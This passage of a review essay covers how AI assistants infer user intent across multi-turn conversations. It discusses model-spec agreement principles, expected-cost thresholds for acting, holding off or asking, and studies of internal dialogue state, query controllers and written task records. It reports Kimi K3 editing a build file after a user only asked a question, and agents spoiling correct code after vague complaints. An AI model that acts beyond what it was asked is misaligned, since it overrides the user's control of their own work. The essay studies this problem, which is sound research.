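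OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarises two further principles, which the company added in September 2025. The assistant may act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should also favour reversible actions and tell the user about any irreversible ones.

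These principles don't require an assistant to ask about every detail. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions on the world.

OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* again on 29 October 2026. The company's summary, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, lists five values, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". The revision also clarifies how the model should understand what people want and changes the guidance on side effects.

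Under the September 2025 principle, "Why is this slow?" is not explicit agreement to a rewrite. Whether it is implicit agreement depends on the conversation. The question may well be a request if the developer has spent an hour asking the assistant to make one function after another faster, but it probably isn't if they have just opened the file. The principle correctly makes agreement the test, but the assistant still has to work out whether the user has agreed.

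*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Anthropic means the document to inform the public, and also uses it in training to influence how the models behave.

Published rules don't show how often a model follows them. Lim and Neo's audit tested no Claude model and only one from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra. Of the three models tested, it acted on questions least often, but the models differ in many ways, so we can't attribute the result to OpenAI's rules.

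### Act, hold or ask

An assistant that is unsure whether a message is a request can act on it, hold off, or ask the user. The calculation for turn 4 of the hotel conversation compared only acting and holding off. Asking has a penalty, *c*, which is the same whatever the user wanted, provided that the reply makes clear whether the message was a request.

For illustration, suppose the penalty is 9 for a wrong action (*a*), 3 for a missed request (*b*), and 0.5 for a question (*c*), and the probability that the message is a request (*p*) is 0.7.

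| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.3 × 9 | 2.7 |
| Hold off | 0.7 × 3 | 2.1 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Acting is the worst choice even though the message is more likely than not to be a request, because a wrong action is three times as bad as a missed request. Asking is by far the best choice. If the user has asked a question, the assistant should answer it whichever option it chooses. For example, it can explain why the function is slow and add, "Would you like me to rewrite it?"

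Asking is better than holding off when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, and better than acting when *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*a*. With the same values, the assistant should hold off when *p* is below about 0.17, ask when it is between about 0.17 and 0.94, and act when it is higher. If *c* were greater than *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is 2.25 here, asking would never be the best choice, and the assistant would act whenever *p* was above 0.75.

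This table keeps the other costs the same and changes only the cost of a wrong action, which is higher when the action is hard to undo:

| Possible action | Cost if wrong | Hold off | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a small edit that is easy to undo | 1 | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| Rewrite working code | 9 | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.94 | Above 0.94 |
| Publish a new version of the program | 100 | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.995 | Above 0.995 |

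The last row resembles an invented example in the guidelines for Lim and Neo's judge. A developer asks how to release a new version of a tool, and the agent releases it. Other people may download the new version before the developer can withdraw it, so the agent should be almost certain that the developer wants a release before it acts.

In one of the real audits, the user asked Kimi K3 whether there was a better way to handle software builds. In its reasoning, the model noted that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", and that the user wanted an explanation and "possibly implementation". It then edited the file, although it had recognised the uncertainty and a short question would have resolved it.

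The calculation leaves some things out. A user who has already answered four questions is likely to find the fifth more annoying, and the reply may not settle the matter. The assistant can also often learn more without asking, for example by reading the code or running the tests. This won't show whether the developer wants a rewrite, but it may show that the function isn't slow.

After a complaint, *p* is the probability that the user has found a real fault. This too is only an estimate, and Bui's results suggest that a vague complaint can make a model overestimate it. Bui compares agents with a similar formula, which averages the harm from spoiling correct work and the harm from leaving real faults. In the test where a reviewer challenged submitted code, Gemini 3.8 Flash spoiled 16.7 per cent of the correct work and made no edit in response to 16.7 per cent of the valid complaints. With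 the notes, it spoiled none but made no edit in response to 38.5 per cent of the valid complaints.

If the penalty is 9 for spoiling correct work and 3 for leaving a fault, the average penalty is about 1.0 without the notes and 0.6 with them, assuming that every edit after a valid complaint fixes the fault. If the two penalties are swapped, the average is still 1.0 without the notes but rises to 1.7 with them. The notes are worth using only where spoiling correct work is a more serious mistake than leaving a fault.

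## Does an assistant need an explicit record of the task?

A language model that reads the whole conversation still has to work out which requirements hold, because the conversation contains old ones as well as current ones. A separate list of current requirements could help, though the model already has everything the user has written, and a list can contain mistakes and leave things out.

Both positions predate current assistants. *Effective Sequence-to-Sequence Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) describes two ways to build a tracker. One reads every turn, so it has all the information but gets slower as the conversation grows. The other reads only the most recent turns and a record of the state before them. If a remark fits no slot in that record, such as "That one looks a bit dated", the second tracker would lose it once it was no longer among the recent turns.

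*Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023) found that language models were poor at writing a belief state. But when given a correct one, some replied about as well as earlier systems trained for the purpose.

### Is the record already inside the model?

Dokme and Heck (*Lost with a Map*, 2026) looked for signs of a record inside eight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as the models read conversations from MultiWOZ and SGD without a written belief state. They trained readouts, small programs that predict something about the conversation from the numbers a model computes at one position in the text. They focused mainly on the last position before the model writes a database query.

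At that position, the readouts identified the active domains, such as hotels or restaurants, with an F1 of 0.93 to 0.98, and the slots the user had filled with an F1 of 0.75 to 0.81. But three turns after the user had stated a value, the readouts identified it only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 96 to 99 per cent at the words where the user had stated it. So just before the model acts, its internal state shows fairly clearly that the user has specified a price range, but not which one.

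But the values weren't lost, because accuracy rose to between 62 and 94 per cent when Dokme and Heck supplied the name of the slot. The models may retrieve many values only once they start to fill in the slot.

When a user changes a value, both the old and new values can still be read from the model's internal state at the words where the user stated them. This is partly inevitable, because these models can't revise what they have already computed for earlier words. A model could still work out which value is current when it acts. Dokme and Heck tested this with 960 constructed examples in which the wording of the update determined which of two values was current. Their readouts identified the current value 51 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. More complex readouts, tested on four of the models, did no better.

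A model may be able to tell which value is current even when the readout is weak. The examples came in pairs with opposite answers, and the largest Llama model answered both correctly in 72 per cent of pairs. The smallest Qwen model did so in 3 per cent. It usually got one right and one wrong, as it would if it gave the same answer to both. Where the readout was wrong, three of the larger models chose correctly 76 to 82 per cent of the time. These models may store the information in a form the readouts can't detect, or work it out while writing.

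### Hiding the old value

Dokme and Heck tested whether the models use these earlier mentions by masking them, which prevents the models from using those words when processing later ones. Masking a value the user had stated at least three turns earlier cut the models' accuracy in choosing it from 47–61 per cent to 20–24 per cent. Masking other passages of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

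They then built 214 pairs of conversations that were identical except for the final update, which either kept the first value, *v*₁, or replaced it with *v*₂. They measured the model's preference for the first value as

*z* = log P(*v*₁) − log P(*v*₂)

Masking the first value lowered *z* by an average of 14.66 when that value was current and 6.31 when the user had replaced it. The replaced value therefore had less effect on the models' output, but it still had some. A fall of 6.31 divides the ratio of the two probabilities by about 550. After turn 3 of the hotel conversation, the original dates could still make a model more likely to search for two nights.

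This influence can also cause errors. When users changed a value in simulated bookings, the smallest Qwen model used only the old value in 29 of 753 cases, and the smallest Llama model did so in 121 of 884. Masking the old mention corrected 17 of the 28 Qwen errors on which every version of the test could run, and 47 of the 121 Llama errors. Masking a random passage corrected only 3 and 8. This is stronger evidence that old requirements interfere than Chen and colleagues' counts of outdated content in wrong answers. An assistant couldn't use the same remedy directly, because it would first have to identify the outdated mention, which the researchers already knew.

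The models left requirements out far more often than they used old ones. In 500 simulated conversations, the smallest Qwen model made 687 omissions. In 197 of these, the readout showed that the slot was active, and the model didn't favour a wrong value when given the slot's name. When Dokme and Heck added only that name to the query, the model supplied the correct value in 93 per cent of these cases. Where the model favoured a wrong value, adding the name worked in only 13 per cent of 38 cases. Like the models that broke rules they could still state, this one often had the information it needed but didn't use it.

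### Correcting a query without keeping a record

Dokme and Heck used these results to build a controller that edits the model's query before it reaches the database:

1. The model writes its query as usual.
2. A readout estimates the probability that each slot belongs in the query. The controller proposes adding a missing slot if the probability is above 0.70 and removing an existing one if it is below 0.50.
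3. The controller checks the user's messages. It keeps any slot for which the user has explicitly given a value, and fills each new slot with the latest value the user has stated. It replaces an existing value only if the user has since given a different one in a message that signals a change.
4. If the edited query isn't valid, the controller sends the original.

The controller keeps no list of values between turns. Dokme and Heck compared it with methods that write out the complete state before each query, using five models and 1,000 simulated users' goals per model. These are the averages, in per cent:

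| Method | Exactly correct queries | Tasks completed | Correct queries left correct | Wrong queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8 | 27.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Model writes the state, no examples | 35.3 | 32.8 | 50.3 | 20.9 |
| Model writes the state, ten examples | 39.3 | 36.3 | 52.3 | 25.1 |
| Small trained tracker writes the state | 54.9 | 37.2 | 65.4 | 40.2 |
| Controller | 62.1 | 37.1 | 96.5 | 40.1 |
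| Query built from the correct state | 98.3 | 42.3 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Every method that wrote out the state completed more tasks than the model alone, and the trained tracker did as well as the controller. But these methods also made many correct queries wrong, including about half of them when the models wrote the state themselves. Even with almost perfect queries, only 42.3 per cent of tasks succeeded, so most of the remaining failures must have other causes, such as what the assistant says after its search.

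Some of the controller's advantage comes from simple checks. Removing values the database doesn't allow would by itself have raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8 to 44.5 per cent. The controller also does little to determine which value is current. It corrected 83 per cent of the omissions where the model didn't favour a wrong value, but only 13 per cent of those where it did.

On conversations written by people, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries by 15.8 percentage points, about half its gain with simulated users. The five models each had at most 32 billion parameters. Each simulated user wanted only one kind of service, so the test doesn't show whether the controller would help when a user switches from asking about hotels to asking about trains.

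The controller could also record a rejected proposal, such as Sintra, as a requirement, especially if its rules treat "instead" as a sign of change. A tracker that always takes the most recent value could make the same error.

### Keeping a written record

A more direct test is to give an assistant a written record and see whether it completes more tasks. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) did this with eight models and simulated users. The record has two parts. The first is a set of facts, such as the price of a flight, that a program extracts from the results of searches and other tools. The second is a list of the user's goals, the missing information and the conditions that apply, which the model updates before each reply. The model marks each goal as active, pending, completed or blocked. The user doesn't see this list, but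 the model receives it on the next turn.

In one example, a user wants to change a flight, but it turns out that their ticket type doesn't allow changes. The system marks the change as blocked, makes cancelling and rebooking the active goal, and keeps the user's requirement for a checked bag.

Tao and colleagues compared this method with an agent that kept the whole history and with one that periodically summarised it. These are GPT-5.5's average scores out of 100:

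| Method | Shop customer service | Airline customer service | Travel planning | Tasks across several services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 77.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 | 22.5 |
| Summaries | 52.0 | 48.5 | 30.2 | 25.5 |
| Written record | 80.5 | 66.5 | 40.5 | 29.8 |

The record helped most when the assistant had to coordinate several services. In customer service, summaries did much worse than the whole conversation history, perhaps because they dropped details such as order numbers. A record that replaces the conversation therefore has to be precise.

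The method also stores facts separately and shortens the history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking what the user wants. With GPT-4.1, the complete method scored 67.0 on customer service. It scored 65.5 without the list of goals, missing information and conditions, and 63.9 without either part of the record, so the list accounted for 1.5 points of a modest 3.1-point gain.

An older system, *DiagGPT* (Cao, 2023), kept a stack of topics. GPT-4 managed the stack, much as handwritten rules manage questions in issue-based dialogue management. On each turn, it could create a topic, finish the current one, stay on it, return to an earlier one or load a checklist for a new task. It could choose only one of these actions per turn, which is awkward when a user finishes one topic and starts another in the same message.

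Cao compared the system with GPT-4 alone in 20 scenarios, such as ordering food. Both received a goal and a six-item checklist, and another copy of GPT-4 played the user. Both completed every task, but the system with the stack took an average of 7.0 rounds, compared with 7.7 for GPT-4 alone. Human judges preferred the system with the stack in 15 of the 20 scenarios. This test used a simplified version with fewer actions and mainly measured progress through a checklist, so it is only weak evidence of how well the stack handles interruptions. Cao illustrates interruptions with a medical consultation in which a patient asks about COVID-19 partway through the doctor's questions.

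### Restating the whole request

Another approach is to rewrite the conversation as a single, complete request before the assistant answers. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model called the Mediator does this. It follows rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. Under one rule, it collects the details the user has given and ignores the assistant's replies.

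Liu and colleagues used four kinds of task from Laban and colleagues' test, in which a simulated user reveals a request in parts. They put the parts in a logical order and ran each conversation five times. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Whole request in one message | Request in parts | In parts, with the Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
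| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The Mediator recovered between 54 and 62 per cent of the loss. With GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues also tried a summary of the conversation, which scored 54.7 per cent, and the memory system Mem0, which scored 56.5 per cent. Storing facts evidently helped much less than stating what the user now wanted done with them.

Liu and colleagues explain the loss by separating two abilities, working out what the user wants and then doing it. If *R* is the reply, *C* the conversation and *I* a possible intent, then

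P(*R* | *C*) = Σ P(*R* | *I*) × P(*I* | *C*)

where the sum covers every possible intent. They argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap alone, because users leave necessary information out of the conversation. Their own test is weak evidence for this. By the last message, the simulated user has supplied every part of the request, and the Mediator works from the same conversation plus some general rules. The models seem to have used the available information badly, which training might improve, as Chen and colleagues' method did for most kinds of conversation they tested.

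The Mediator is also a poor fit for comments. Its instructions are to produce a "clear and complete user request", so it would have to turn "That one looks a bit dated" into a request. If it also ignored the assistant's replies, it couldn't identify which hotel the user meant.

### Letting the user see the record

A hidden record can contain mistakes that the user can't correct. In *OnGoal*, Coscia, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested a chat program that displays the user's goals. GPT-4o identifies the goals in each message and combines them with earlier ones, replacing any that the user has contradicted. It then marks whether the assistant's reply satisfies, contradicts or ignores each goal. In normal use, people can mark goals as complete or restore old ones.

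Twenty people used an assistant to write an article for two imaginary bosses, whose six demands partly conflicted. Ten used OnGoal, and the other ten used a simpler program that also listed the demands, so the study tests OnGoal's extra feedback more than the list.

People using OnGoal reported less mental demand (2.7 vs. 3.9) and less effort reviewing their progress (2.0 vs. 3.2 on a five-point scale). But there was no evidence that the assistant satisfied more of their goals. Participants rated how well the program identified goals at 4.1 out of 5, but the accuracy of its judgements of the replies at only 2.9. One participant described "fighting the LLM" over what the article should be like.

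The demands stayed the same throughout the study, and Coscia and colleagues had turned off the controls for changing goals, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice and correct an outdated requirement. Participants found the list of requirements more accurate than the judgments of replies, and an assistant could still show the list without judging its own replies.

### A record that combines the theories

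The three families of theory suggest a record with more parts than a form. Questions under discussion provide a list of open questions, and Farkas and Bruce's Table adds a place for proposals not yet accepted. Dialogue acts help the assistant divide a message into separate moves, such as thanks followed by a request. Coherence relations connect each move to the part of the record it concerns.

Suppose that after turn 3 the assistant has confirmed a stay from 12 to 15 May. It responds to turn 4 by showing a newer hotel as well as the first. The record after each of the user's next three messages, before the assistant replies, could look like this:

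| Part of the record | Turn 4: "That one looks a bit dated." | Turn 5: "What does the train to Porto cost?" | Turn 6: "Maybe Sintra instead? No, keep Lisbon." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active requirements | Lisbon, 12 to 15 May, under 150 euros | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Open questions | Will this hotel do? | What is the fare? Will either hotel do? | Will either hotel do? |
| Pending proposals | First hotel, which the user may not want | First hotel, newer hotel | First hotel, newer hotel |
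| Paused tasks | None | Lisbon hotel search | None |
| Inactive values | Two nights | Two nights | Two nights, Sintra |

At turn 4, the assistant can record the user's doubt without deciding whether the user has rejected the hotel. It shouldn't add "modern" to the requirements unless the user confirms it.

At turn 5, the assistant pauses the hotel search to find the train fare. Once it has answered, it removes the fare question from the list and resumes the search. Porto doesn't become a requirement unless the user asks for help with the journey. S3-DST, by contrast, would probably keep a single state for the train and the hotel.

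In turn 6, "Maybe Sintra instead?" adds Sintra to the pending proposals, and "No, keep Lisbon" then moves Sintra to the inactive values. The assistant searches using only the active requirements, but it can still answer if the user later asks, "What was the other town I mentioned?"

Each entry should also include the number of the turn it came from, so the assistant can check the user's own words. This record is only an illustration, and none of these studies tests it. Tao and colleagues' record is the most similar, but it has no separate place for proposals the user has rejected. A fuller record gives the assistant more to keep up to date, and outdated entries can do harm, as Zhu and Yuan's reminders did.
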